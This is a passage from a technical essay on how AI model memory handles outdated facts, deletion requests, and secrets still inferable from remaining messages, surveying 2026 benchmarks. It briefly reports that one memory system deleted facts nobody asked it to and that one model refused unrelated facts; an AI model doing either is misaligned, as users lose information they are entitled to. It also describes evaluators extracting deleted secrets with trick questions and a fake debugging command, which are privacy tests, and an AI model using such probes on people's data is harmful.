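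Expiry dates work well for facts with a natural end, like a booking or the lease Mara shared with Jonas, but poorly for relationships. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) points out that the same type of information can stay current for a long time for one user and only briefly for another. A user's silence about someone is also poor evidence that the relationship has changed. Mara may not mention her father for two months because he is well and they talk by phone. When a relationship's expiry date passes, the assistant should therefore check the fact before relying on it, not retire it.

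### Inferring or asking

An assistant could instead wait for the user to announce a change. In *Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, only an explicit correction can replace a saved fact. This rule keeps "only sixty dollars tonight" from overwriting a usual limit of forty. But it would also leave every outdated fact in STALE in place, since nobody in those scenarios makes a correction. Guo and colleagues heard from users whose AI companions held on to old descriptions of them. One complained, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded."

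Silent inference catches more changes but also makes new mistakes. Sun and He tested their system on cases where nothing relevant had changed. The earlier version wrongly treated facts as outdated in 5% to 58% of them, depending on the type of case. The final version did so in at most 5%, and still caught 87.5% of real changes. That is good enough for tracking a change of commute, but a 5% error rate is high for divorces and deaths because they are rare. At those rates, an assistant that checked 1,000 users in a month when ten had separated would detect about nine of the separations and wrongly infer about 50 others.

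Questions can bother the user needlessly, even though asking seems the safest choice. When Sun and He's system added a question to its answer, the models that judged the results rated 56% to 94% of the questions unnecessary and 10% to 42% intrusive. Without the questions, the system's score on STALE fell by only 1.3 points, and it rewrote 3% of the answers that needed no change, down from 80%. The software developers studied in *MemoSync* (2026) also wanted fewer confirmations and saw no need for one after a clear instruction.

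Models also aren't good at deciding when to check a memory or ask the user about it. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, found them better at recognizing when to check than when to ask, though only three of the 12 differences were statistically significant.

The right choice depends on what each mistake would cost:

| Event | If the assistant misses it | If the assistant wrongly infers it |
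|---|---|---|
| New job | Sends mail to an old address, perhaps with client details | Uses the wrong job title until Mara corrects it |
| Breakup | Suggests an anniversary dinner, or shares her plans with Jonas | Leaves Jonas out of plans, or reveals a suspicion that he may read on a shared screen |
| Death | Reminds Mara to ring her father | Refers to a living man in the past tense and drops him as her emergency contact |

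Suppose p is the probability that the change has happened. Keeping the old fact has an expected loss of pM, where M is the loss from missing a real change. Retiring it has an expected loss of (1 − p)F, where F is the loss from a false inference. Asking has a loss of A either way. The assistant should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. If M and F are both 1 for a job title and A is 0.6, asking is never the best option, because the smaller of p and 1 − p is at most 0.5. If M and F are both 10 for a breakup and A is 2, the assistant should ask whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8. The numbers are only illustrations, but one policy for all facts works badly because these losses differ from fact to fact.

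For a breakup or a death, the assistant can reduce all three harms by limiting how it uses the old fact while that fact is in doubt. It stops suggesting anniversary dinners and calls to Mara's father, without deleting anything or announcing the change. *REMORA* (2026), a design for a spoken memory assistant, follows a similar principle. A wrong answer to a question does little harm because the user can ignore it and ask again, while a wrong, unrequested reminder interrupts them. If the assistant stops mentioning Jonas for a few weeks and turns out to be wrong, Mara has lost very little.

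When a task does depend on the answer, the assistant can ask about the task. It can ask "Should I book for one or two?" without mentioning a separation, whereas "Have you and Jonas split up?" is intrusive if the guess is right and alarming if it is wrong. Sun and He also warn that putting a sensitive change into words can entrench a wrong inference. An emergency contact is an exception, because a mistake there could be dangerous. The assistant should keep the current one until Mara names another, and could ask her to check all her emergency details once a year, whatever has happened.

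## Deleting a person from a memory store and from everything made from it

When a fact becomes outdated, an assistant usually keeps it as history. Jonas can ask for it to be deleted instead. Suppose he wrote to Mara after the breakup, "I'm at 14 Harbour Road now, could you drop my boxes off on Sunday?" and later asks her assistant's provider to remove his address. By then the software has made several other things from his message.

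| Object | What it contains | If the provider deletes only the message |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Jonas's words, with sender and date | Gone |
| Weekly summary | "Jonas has moved to 14 Harbour Road. Mara is returning his boxes. Her sister arrives on Friday." | Unchanged |
| Profile entry | "Jonas lives at 14 Harbour Road" | Unchanged |
| Embeddings | One for each of these texts | Those of the summary and profile entry remain, and the message's own may too |
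| Saved plan | "Sunday: drive to 14 Harbour Road with the boxes" | Unchanged |

The next time Mara asks about Jonas, the assistant can read his address from the profile entry. Search also still uses the embeddings, and someone with the right software can sometimes reconstruct a short text from its embedding. Backups and legal holds can preserve further copies.

Products often leave users to find the copies themselves. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on assistants with lasting memory and the public documentation of several products. It reports that ChatGPT users have to delete saved memories, past chats, files and data from connected apps separately.

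### What survives when only the original goes

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a deleted secret survives in a summary. They planted artificial secrets such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in chat histories from LongMemEval. The software stored each history as raw text, a list of key personal facts, or one-sentence summaries. The researchers then deleted the secret in various ways and tried to recover it by asking for it directly, asking what the assistant remembered about the user, and imitating a developer's debugging command. The deletion test used 50 histories.

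Deleting only the original text left the secret recoverable in 19% to 22% of cases when the store held key facts or summaries. With key facts and the model Gemma 3 12B, the rate was 21% both before and after the deletion, which had therefore achieved nothing. Three fuller methods left no recoverable secrets:

- cleaning the original and writing the summaries again from the cleaned text
- removing the secret from every copy, recalculating the embeddings and dropping any entry left empty
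- replacing the secret with "[REDACTED]" in every copy and recalculating the embeddings

The 20% figure is probably too low for an address. Condensing the histories into key facts had already removed most of the secrets, which were random codes and didn't look worth remembering. A model asked to list key facts about Jonas would very likely keep his address. The test also counted only exact repetitions, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

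*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) added a control group by running every invented user through the same software twice. In one run, the assistant received a secret code, built a summary and then deleted the original message. In the other, a neutral message replaced the code. The summary joined the stored records word for word, so the test involved a copy of the code that was known to survive the deletion.

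After the deletion, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the code for 68% of 200 users when asked one direct question. In a second group of 200 users, with unfamiliar types of code and wording, it produced the code for 64%. Assistants that had never received the code never produced it, which rules out lucky guesses.

A model can reconstruct a secret from a store that holds no complete copy of it. In another experiment, the store held the three parts of each code in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three small models reassembled the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part, the number, was missing, none could, although their answers often still contained the other two parts. An assistant could reassemble Jonas's address in the same way if one entry gave his street and another his house number.

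Saleh and colleagues also found that a perfect result can come from a mistake in the test. With one answer format, the scoring software recorded no recovered codes for two of the models, although about three quarters of their replies contained the code in a place the software didn't check.

### Fading is a different operation

Many memory systems "forget" by giving old entries less weight in search. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from deletion, since some version of the memory remains stored. One system it describes, ScrapMem, gradually lowers the resolution of old scrapbook pages. Another, Kumiho, leaves outdated memories out of normal searches but returns them when someone explicitly asks.

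Fading reduces clutter, but it doesn't fulfil Jonas's request. A low weight hides an entry only while something else matches the question better. If Mara asks where Jonas lives, a faded entry with his address may be the only match, and the assistant will use it. Ding and colleagues found that only 66 of the 435 works dealt with forgetting, compared with 269 on retrieval, and that fading was the usual approach to forgetting.

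### Following the address through the store

To find every copy, the software must record where each object came from at the time it makes it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a path of four steps: identify the affected copies, invalidate them, remove cached versions and rebuild the rest from permitted sources. For Jonas's address, the full procedure could look like this:

1. Whenever the software makes a summary, profile entry, embedding or plan, it saves the identifiers of everything it used.
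2. When the request arrives, it finds every record that states the address and immediately hides those records from search, along with everything made from them.
3. It follows the links to the end, because a plan may come from a profile entry that came from a summary.
4. It deletes each copy that has no other source and rebuilds the others from the records that remain.
5. It deletes the original records, their embeddings and any cached text.
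6. It blocks the address from entering the store again.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, put much of this into a working system. They represent the store as a dependency graph, in which every memory, summary or other object is a point and an arrow runs from each source to whatever the software made from it. For a set D of memories to delete, the affected objects are

Dep(D) = {v : a path of arrows leads from some m in D to v}.

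If D contains only Jonas's message, Dep(D) contains the weekly summary, the profile entry and the plan.

The software then uses a reference count, the number of sources an object still has, to find objects based only on deleted material. Suppose the weekly summary used six messages, one of them from Jonas. Its count falls from six to five, so the software keeps it. The profile entry used only Jonas's message, so its count falls to zero and the software deletes it. Wang and colleagues define the count as the number of objects that depend on a point, which is not the number this procedure needs.

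The third part is a blocklist of deleted memories' identifiers. The software checks it during every search, so a deleted memory stops appearing at once even if its embedding is still in the search index. When the list exceeds 100 entries, the software rebuilds the index.

In tests on medical exam questions, the share of deleted items that the assistant could still answer from memory fell from 78% to 14% on one dataset, from 84% to 30% on another and from 68% to 26% on a third. Accuracy on the items it was meant to keep changed by at most two percentage points. Exam questions are quite unlike a mailbox, though, and we can learn little from these results about summaries that combine several people's messages.

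### A summary that rests on several people's messages

*Agentic Unlearning* is inconsistent about such summaries. Its formula removes everything in Dep(D), which would delete the weekly summary, including the note that Mara's sister arrives on Friday. The procedure in its text keeps anything that has other sources. But lowering the count of sources doesn't change the summary's wording, so it would still contain "14 Harbour Road".

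The software should instead withdraw the summary and write a new one from the five remaining messages. It shouldn't give the model the old summary to edit, because the model might keep a detail that came only from Jonas. Saleh and colleagues tested this approach by deleting every summary that had used the secret message and rebuilding those that had other sources. They recovered no codes afterwards, though their software had a complete record of sources, which a real product may lack.

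Biringa, Yannul and colleagues (2026), in *Stashbird*, describe a memory system that handles shared sources fact by fact. For each fact r, it keeps the set P(r) of messages that support it. To delete message d, it takes d out of the set:

P(r) ← P(r) \ {d}.

The software removes a fact if no messages supporting it remain, and otherwise keeps it. An entry for a person or place that has lost all its support can stay as a connecting point with its details cleared. The software hides affected group summaries from search until it has rewritten them. Stashbird passed the researchers' checks in all 263 test deletions. The researchers had specified in advance which facts came from which messages, so the tests show that the bookkeeping works but don't show whether a model can identify sources correctly.

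Keeping facts that have other support is right if Mara wants to delete one message. It can be wrong for Jonas, who wants the provider to remove information about him, whoever supplied it. If his sister also wrote to Mara that he had moved to Harbour Road, the address would have a second source and Stashbird would keep it. To meet his request, the software has to start with every record that states the address, not just the ones Jonas wrote. Even then, someone may be able to work out the address from messages that never state it.

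Rebuilding can also introduce errors. In the MemShift tests by Xu and colleagues, ordinary code was more reliable than a model after deletions as well, so code should recalculate any list of the people Mara meets most often. A model can rewrite the prose summary, but the software should then search the new text for the address before making it available.

### When the links are missing

Many existing stores can't follow this procedure because nobody recorded the links. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) notes that two well-known systems, Mem0 and Zep, change one entry or connection at a time without re-examining the facts that depend on it. Ding and colleagues point out that a system that condenses its memories may have destroyed the record of their sources. Asking a model afterwards which sources it used is a poor substitute because it may leave some out.

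The provider could still search the whole store for "Harbour Road", which would find exact copies but miss "Jonas's new place by the water". A more thorough option is to discard everything the software derived after Jonas's message arrived and rebuild it from the remaining messages. If his was message 19,001 of 20,000, the software would have to reprocess the 999 later ones. The older the message, the more the software has to reprocess, but the provider doesn't need to know which summaries used it. Without a saved version of the store from just before the message, the software has to start from the beginning.

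### Keeping the address from coming back

A removal request to the provider doesn't delete Jonas's message from Mara's mailbox, so the software would import it again at the next synchronisation. The blocklist in *Agentic Unlearning* wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it contains the store's own identifiers, and the re-imported message might get a new one.

Each email has a fixed identifier in its header, which the provider can use to block the message. The provider should store the identifier as a code made with a secret key, as it does with senders' addresses, so that the blocklist doesn't become another record of who wrote to Mara. This wouldn't block a forwarded copy or a photo of an envelope.

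Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that compares the content instead. When someone deletes a code, the software saves a keyed fingerprint of it and rejects any new entry with the same fingerprint. The filter blocked every attempt to save the exact code again, but it does not catch different spellings, so "14 Harbour Rd" would pass. It also does not remove copies already in the store, and asking the direct question recovered as many codes with the filter on as before.

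Blocking new entries is still worthwhile, because an assistant can repeat deleted information in an answer, which the software may then save. In one test, Qwen had recovered the code for 76 users from leftover copies. In a new session, the code came up again for all 76 if the software had saved the answer, and for 64 if it hadn't. Saving the answer made little or no difference with the other two models. The same thing can happen when an assistant also has an adapter trained on Jonas's messages. The model produces the deleted fact from its weights, and the software saves it as a new memory, which Wang and colleagues call backflow.

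A provider could avoid storing the address in any form by using the rule "save no home address for this contact", with the contact identified by a keyed code. The rule would also block new spellings of the address and Jonas's next address, as long as the software recognises that an entry is about him.

### Plans and caches in a running assistant

Some assistants run for weeks without a reset. Such an assistant may have Jonas's address in its current conversation, in an unfinished plan and in the model's cache, which stores intermediate calculations for text the model has already processed so that it doesn't have to repeat them. The calculations for any text after the address may also depend on it.

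Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested what a deletion does to an assistant in this state in *Forgetting Without Restarting*. In each of 280 scripted sessions, a piece of private information entered through memory or a tool, and the assistant used it in answers, summaries or plans. Later tasks gave the assistant a reason to use it again, such as making an appointment near the user's home. The table shows how often the information appeared in the answer, in an instruction to a tool or in a new memory.

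| Method | Facts from memory | Facts from tools | Office and travel tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Delete the memory entry | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Tell the model to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% |
| Remove the source, keep what the model made from it | 84% | 94% | 39% |
| Remove the source and everything made from it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Go back and replay without the information | 0% | 0% | 0% |

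Deleting the memory entry made no difference, because the running session no longer relied on it. Telling the model to forget seemed to work better, but in a smaller test with six differently worded questions, at least one extracted the information in every session. The most obvious question was what the model had been told to forget.

A model can also act on deleted information without stating it. In 30 further sessions, the assistant had to choose between two similar providers. The user had earlier ruled one out, then withdrawn the objection. An assistant that had never seen the objection avoided that provider 32% of the time. After the researchers deleted the memory entry, the assistant avoided the provider every time. After they removed the source but kept the model's own notes, it avoided the provider 80% of the time. It never mentioned the objection, so a search of its answers would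 not have revealed the objection's influence.

Replaying the session solved both problems. If R is the assistant's state and o is what it reads at each step, then

R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t),

where F stands for the model and the software around it. Suppose the address first enters at step τ of a session with T steps. Everything up to step τ − 1 is exactly as it would have been without the address, so the software can return to that point. It then repeats the remaining T − τ + 1 steps with the address left out. In a session of 40 steps where the address enters at step 31, that means repeating ten.

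Cutting only the address out of the cache doesn't work, because the calculations for later text have already used it. Between 13% and 93% of sessions still leaked the address, depending on the type of task. Removing everything made from the address stopped the leaks, but it also removed plans and notes that the assistant would have had anyway. Mara might lose the whole Sunday plan, including her lunch with a friend.

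Replay needed an average of 133 tokens of new computation, compared with 1,235 for a complete restart and 202 for a restart that reused the cache in the ordinary way. That is about a third less than common practice, though the sessions were short and the models small. Replay also can't retract an email containing Jonas's address that the assistant has already sent to a removal company, and it can't show what Mara would have typed if the assistant had answered differently.

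### Asking the assistant to forget

Jonas's request goes to the provider, which can run the deletion procedure directly. Mara is more likely to type "please forget Jonas's address" into the chat. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such requests with a benchmark called BEMULA, which contains 50 long, invented conversations with 135 requests of six types to forget something.

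| Type | Requests | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 32 | A medical check-up in December 2024 |
| Several facts | 23 | A plan to study nursing and a favourite cycling route |
| Whole category | 26 | All financial information |
| Inferred fact | 13 | How long the user has lived in their home, which they never stated |
| Period of time | 20 | Everything around June 2024 |
| Replacement | 21 | Forget three favourite cuisines and remember only Italian |

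Each conversation has a control version that replaces the requests with small talk and changes nothing else. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could state that fact in the control version. Otherwise, a system that had never stored anything would appear to forget perfectly.

The score combines four percentages. F is how often the system no longer gives the fact when asked normally, and A is how often it withstands five kinds of trick question. P is how often it still knows unrelated facts, and L is how often it can learn a new fact of the same kind:

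Score = √(F × A) × √(P × L).

The score is zero if any of the four values is zero, so deleting everything and deleting nothing both score zero. The best result came from LangMem, an open-source memory system, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its values of 40.6, 35.7, 74.0 and 89.5 give a score of 31.0.

| System | GPT-5.6-Luna: forgot | Kept other facts | Score | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: forgot | Kept other facts | Score |
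|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 26.8 | 73.3 | 23.1 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 28.5 |
| Simple search | 14.7 | 67.3 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 64.7 | 8.2 |
| LangMem | 37.9 | 20.0 | 12.4 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 31.0 |
| Mem0 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 86.7 | 11.5 |
| A-mem | 33.0 | 59.3 | 20.7 | 29.5 | 54.0 | 17.7 |
| LightMem | 17.9 | 88.0 | 15.1 | 12.9 | 94.0 | 10.2 |
| SimpleMem | 16.1 | 82.7 | 15.0 | 17.9 | 84.7 | 16.5 |

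Xie and colleagues also counted the requests for which a system got every question right. No system did so for more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). This measure is very strict, because a request fails if the system gets even one trick question or unrelated fact wrong, or if a trick question couldn't extract the fact even in the control version. The "forgot" columns are a fairer measure, but the scores in them are still poor.

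Requests to forget fail mainly because most of them never reach the store as an instruction to delete. Simple search saves the request like any other message, so "please forget that Jonas lives at 14 Harbour Road" adds another copy of his address. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation once and never changes the result. LightMem updates its entries only offline, after the conversation. A-mem can rewrite an old note but can't remove it. Mem0 has a delete operation, but it runs only when a model calls it, which seldom happened.

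LangMem was the only system tested that could remove entries during the conversation, and the researchers had to switch that function on. It can delete only notes that its search has just found, so any the search misses stay in the store. When the full history is in the prompt, there is no store to edit, and the model can only follow the instruction to keep quiet.

In other failures, the assistant deleted or withheld too much. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem deleted facts that nobody had asked it to, including the user's street address. Its 20% score on unrelated facts is only partly due to these deletions, since it had stored only about half the tested facts in the control version. When DeepSeek had the full history, it lost 81 of the 150 questions about unrelated facts. In 66 of those, it said it didn't have the information. If Mara asked such an assistant to forget Jonas's address, it might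 also refuse to tell her where her sister lives.

After replacement requests, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time with the two stronger models. But no system withstood more than 30.5% of the trick questions about the old value. Storing "Italian" gives the assistant a better answer to an ordinary question but doesn't remove the entry about Thai food, so a question that points towards the old value can still retrieve it.

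For most of the memory systems, an indirect question or a yes-or-no guess, such as "Does Jonas live on Harbour Road?", was better at drawing out deleted information than an elaborate attempt to override the deletion request. A family member could ask either kind of question without meaning to trick the system.

BEMULA gave each system only the text of the conversation and never called a delete function itself, so it doesn't test delete buttons. Better models may use such functions more reliably, but they can't delete anything unless the software provides one. When Mara asks her assistant to forget something, the software should pass the request to the same deletion procedure the provider uses for Jonas, and should not save her wording as a new memory. It should also show her the entries it found before deleting them, because she may notice that it missed one or want to keep one. This matters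 most for requests to forget a category or a period of time, which were the hardest in the benchmark.

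## Removing what the remaining messages still reveal

Deleting every copy of a fact can leave enough other information to work it out. Suppose Jonas once wrote to Mara, "It's epilepsy, the tests were clear." At his request, the provider has deleted that message, another about his tablets, and everything the software made from them. No remaining entry mentions his illness, but the store still holds records of appointments and lifts, and remarks from other people. An assistant can infer the diagnosis by reading several of these together.

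### Four messages and a diagnosis

| Message | From | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | Jonas | "Dr Weber at the Lindenhof is running late, so fetch me at four. Your birthday dinner is at Rosso's at eight." |
| B | Mara's aunt | "My new flat is at 12 Park Street, opposite the Lindenhof, the clinic that only treats epilepsy." |
| C | A friend | "Dr Weber, the epilepsy specialist, is speaking at our school on the 3rd." |
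| D | Jonas's sister | "Jonas left his scarf at the Lindenhof after his check-up." |

None of these messages reveals the diagnosis by itself. A and B together do, because they show that Jonas has an appointment at a clinic that treats only epilepsy. A and C reveal it through the doctor, and B and D through the clinic. Each pair is a sufficient set, a group of messages that together reveal the fact but don't if any one of them is missing.

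Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, a benchmark for this problem, state the condition that a deletion has to meet. If T is the set of messages that state the fact, 𝒮 the collection of its sufficient sets and X the set of deleted messages, then

T ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S in 𝒮.

The deletion must include every message that states the fact and at least one message from every sufficient set. A group of messages that includes at least one from every sufficient set is called a cut.

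Here the sufficient sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, D}. Deleting A alone leaves {B, D}, deleting B alone leaves {A, C}, and deleting C or D alone leaves {A, B}. Deleting both A and B breaks all three sets, but Mara's assistant then loses the locations of her birthday dinner and her aunt's home, which have nothing to do with Jonas's health.

Two other pairs, A with D and B with C, are also cuts. Mara loses less if the provider deletes A and D, because she keeps her aunt's address and loses only the dinner and a note about a scarf. Deleting A and D is also safer, because an assistant that can search the web can find out what the Lindenhof treats without B or C. The provider should therefore delete the messages that connect Jonas to the clinic rather than those that describe it. If the store allows editing, the software can remove the sentence about Dr Weber from A and keep the one about the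 dinner.

Four messages are easy to check by hand, but the general problem is harder. For databases, Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* that finding the smallest set of extra deletions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, the lack of a list of the sufficient sets in Mara's mail is a bigger obstacle. Facts in a model's weights can also combine this way, and *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "superficial" if it removes a fact but leaves others that imply it.

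### What the assistant answers and what its memory supports

MemCut contains 456 secrets, which the researchers designed by hand and spread through 15 long, invented conversations. Each secret has, on average, eight clues, which form about 16 sufficient sets. The smallest cut removes three messages on average and never more than five. In a check of the design, a model recovered 96% to 99% of the secrets from their combined clues, and none from the best single clue.

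Zhang and colleagues tested five memory designs with four models. Two keep every message as written, with one searching for single messages and the other for whole sessions. MemoryBank adds daily summaries, Nemori rewrites conversations as short narratives, and LightMem keeps only summaries.

After each deletion, the researchers asked a multiple-choice question about the secret under two conditions. In one, the assistant searched its memory as usual, which shows what it would answer in normal use. In the other, the researchers skipped the search and gave the same model every surviving entry that came from the secret's clues, which shows what it could still work out from the remaining entries. The table gives the percentage of secrets recovered with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other models gave similar results.

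| Memory design | Statement deleted: assistant answers | Statement deleted: memory supports | Ten more messages deleted: assistant answers | Ten more messages deleted: memory supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by message | 60 | 98 | 10 | 44 |
| Search by session | 24 | 99 | 10 | 57 |
| MemoryBank | 40 | 93 | 16 | 72 |
| Nemori | 59 | 85 | 30 | 52 |
| LightMem | 66 | 89 | 23 | 42 |

Across all four models, deleting the messages that stated the secret left 85% to 99% of secrets recoverable from memory. Deleting ten more messages that the model chose still left 39% to 76% recoverable. The two designs that store only the original messages had the same problem, so summaries can't be the main cause.

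Testing the deletions only by asking the assistant questions greatly understates what can still be recovered. After the extra deletions, the design that searches by message answered 10% of the questions, although its memory held enough information to answer 44%. A tester who only asked questions would have missed about three quarters of the recoverable secrets. Those secrets could come out later if someone words a question differently or the provider improves the search.

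### Why similarity search misses the clues

The software used the deletion request as a search query to find the 20 most similar messages, and the model picked ten of them to delete. Ten deletions would have been enough, since no secret needs more than five, but those 20 messages contained only about half of a secret's clues.

In one example, the user asks the assistant to forget that a firm their company hired belongs to the finance chief's wife. The clues form a chain: the company hired Arden Advisory, Nina Shah owns it, Nina is married to Ravi Shah, and Ravi is the finance chief. They come from ordinary records such as a contract, an ownership filing and a table booked for a wedding anniversary. These records share names with the subject of the request but few other words. The seven clues ranked between 3rd and 141st for similarity, and irrelevant messages, such as a booking at the Arden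 Hotel and an address on Arden Street, filled many of the higher ranks.

The top 20 messages contained two clues, each for a different link in the chain. The model deleted both, but each link still had another clue, so the secret could still be inferred. When the model could choose from 50 messages, it found and deleted both clues to the marriage, which broke the chain.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of candidates and deletions on 144 of the secrets. Letting the model choose its ten deletions from 60 candidates instead of 20 lowered the recoverable share by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points. Deleting all 20 of the original candidates lowered it by at most 6.5 points. The wider search also cost fewer unrelated memories, as these results for DeepSeek with search by message show:

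| Candidates | Messages deleted | Of these, not clues | Secrets still recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 20 | 20 | 15.5 | 51% |
| 60 | 10 | 4.5 | 40% |

Even with 60 candidates, between 31% and 58% of secrets remained recoverable, depending on the memory design and the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest following names from message to message instead of searching for similar wording, though they haven't tested this. For Jonas, the software would search for his name, find the Lindenhof and Dr Weber in message A, and then search for those, which would turn up all four messages. In a real mailbox, the search could also return hundreds of others, so a model or a person would still have to pick out the clues.

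The percentages don't show how often this happens in real life, because the researchers planted every clue, and real secrets may have fewer or many more. The deletion methods were also simple. They reused each system's ordinary search, and a purpose-built method might do better.

### Secrets that nobody stated

Jonas can ask the provider to delete his diagnosis because he knows he mentioned it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies secrets that no single conversation reveals, so there is no statement to delete and perhaps nobody who knows to ask. In the paper's example, a user notes the date of an appointment in one chat, mentions a booking code in another, and in a third comes across a directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a particular clinic. When the user later asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant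 may mention the counselling, though the task doesn't require it.

The MemJoin benchmark has 288 invented cases of this kind. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, did an ordinary task three times per case, with instructions not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of the three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. The model disclosed this information in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used, compared with 22.9% when it had the full history and none when it had no history.

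The memory systems disclosed less partly because their searches left out some of the clues. But each system disclosed between one and 15 secrets that the model did not disclose with the full history. Storing less text therefore doesn't reliably prevent these inferences.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the links between records mattered. When several records shared a name or code, they replaced it with a different label each time it appeared. In the 207 cases where the service, place and date all stayed visible, disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with the memory system MemGPT and from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem. This supports removing the messages that connect Jonas to the clinic, since the other facts reveal much less when nothing links them to him.

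Breaking links also made the model refuse more requests and give less helpful answers on tasks that needed the stored content. Masking the personal details themselves stopped the disclosures in both systems, but the share of tasks completed fell from 20.2% to 5.2% with A-Mem and from 18.1% to 7.0% with MemGPT.

A filter that checked finished answers stopped nearly all disclosures without lowering task completion. But the researchers told the filter what the assistant could share in each task, and a real assistant would have to work that out itself. The clues also stay in the store, so a filter wouldn't satisfy Jonas's request.

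### How far a duty to delete should reach

On the narrowest view, the provider has to delete only stated facts and their copies. One argument for this view rests on what *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* calls the Inference Principle, that people who waive their right to privacy over some information also waive it over anything inferred from that information. If Jonas was happy for Mara to know which clinic he visited, he could hardly object when she worked out why. But he accepted this only for Mara, and here her provider's software makes the inference. The narrow duty takes almost nothing away from Mara and is easy to check, but in MemCut it left nearly every secret recoverable.

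A wider duty would cover likely inferences. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that the GDPR treats inferences as "economy class" personal data. Some scholars doubt that the right to erasure covers inferences, and others think a company's cost of producing them can outweigh a person's request. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that almost all business data costs money to produce, so this reasoning would leave the right with no practical effect. They also cite the Court of Justice's 2017 *Nowak* ruling, which applied the right to an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers.

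They propose that a company should have to justify a high-risk inference before drawing it. The company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant and how reliable it is, and people could challenge the result. The provider would have to delete a profile entry such as "Jonas probably has epilepsy" unless it could justify it, which a holiday planner probably couldn't. But the proposal covers conclusions a company draws, so it wouldn't by itself require the provider to delete messages A and D.

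A 2022 ruling by the Court of Justice makes those messages more likely to be protected. The case concerned public declarations of interests that named people's partners, from which a reader could deduce their sexual orientation. Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022) explains that the court decided data which reveals a sensitive fact through "comparison or deduction" is itself sensitive. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes this as a significant expansion of the GDPR's strictest protection. By the same reasoning, message A is probably health data, although it names no illness. Messages B and C aren't about Jonas, so his rights don't cover them, but they don't have to be covered if A and D are deleted.

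In MemCut, keeping the remaining messages from revealing a secret would ideally require deleting three messages on average. Current methods delete more. In the three systems that write summaries, about six of the ten messages that the model chose to delete were not clues, and many secrets could still be recovered.

The broadest duty would require the provider to remove everything from which a determined reader could work out what was deleted. A doctor might guess Jonas's diagnosis from knowing that he stopped driving, gave up swimming alone and avoided clubs with flashing lights. If all such details were removed, Mara would lose most of what her assistant knows about those years, including her own memories of driving him everywhere. Even then, the provider couldn't guarantee that the diagnosis would stay hidden, because the reader could search the web or ask Jonas's sister.

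Chakraborty and colleagues propose a more precise limit for databases. After a deletion, nobody should be able to infer more about the deleted value than they could before the database stored it. Suppose a database holds Alice's area code, 949, and someone later adds that she lives in Irvine, where the code is either 714 or 949. If Alice has her area code deleted, the database must also delete the city, because it narrows the possibilities to two. If the city was stored before the area code, it can stay. In their tests, each deletion required on average 0.3 further deletions in a set of tweets and 5.4 in sensor data from a university campus.

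The loss is small, but the standard would often not protect Jonas. If messages A and B were stored before he told Mara his diagnosis, both could stay, even though together they reveal it. Most clues in MemCut also come before the secret is disclosed. The method also needs a list of rules about which facts imply which others, and nobody has one for a mailbox.

The duty to cover likely inferences is the most reasonable of these, provided it is limited to conclusions an ordinary reader would draw. For Jonas, the provider would delete the stated diagnosis, any stored guess about it, and the parts of messages that connect him to the clinic. Mara would keep the birthday dinner, her aunt's address and her memories of driving him. The provider should tell Jonas plainly that someone who knew him well might still guess the diagnosis.

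*Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) points out that the deletion can also reveal something or stop working later. A gap can itself be a clue, for example if the assistant remembers everyone's appointments that spring except Jonas's. New data can also make deleted information recoverable again, as when his sister next mentions the Lindenhof. To recognise her message as a clue to epilepsy, the software would need to keep a record of the diagnosis it was supposed to delete. A rule like the one for his home address, such as "save nothing about this contact's health", would avoid keeping that record, but it works only if the software recognises the Lindenhof as a clinic.

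## Fine-tuning on correspondence so that one person can be removed later

After Mara fine-tunes a model on her 20,000 messages, nobody can look up what its weights contain about Jonas or Priya. How hard it is to remove either person from the model depends mostly on choices she made before training.

### What fine-tuning retains

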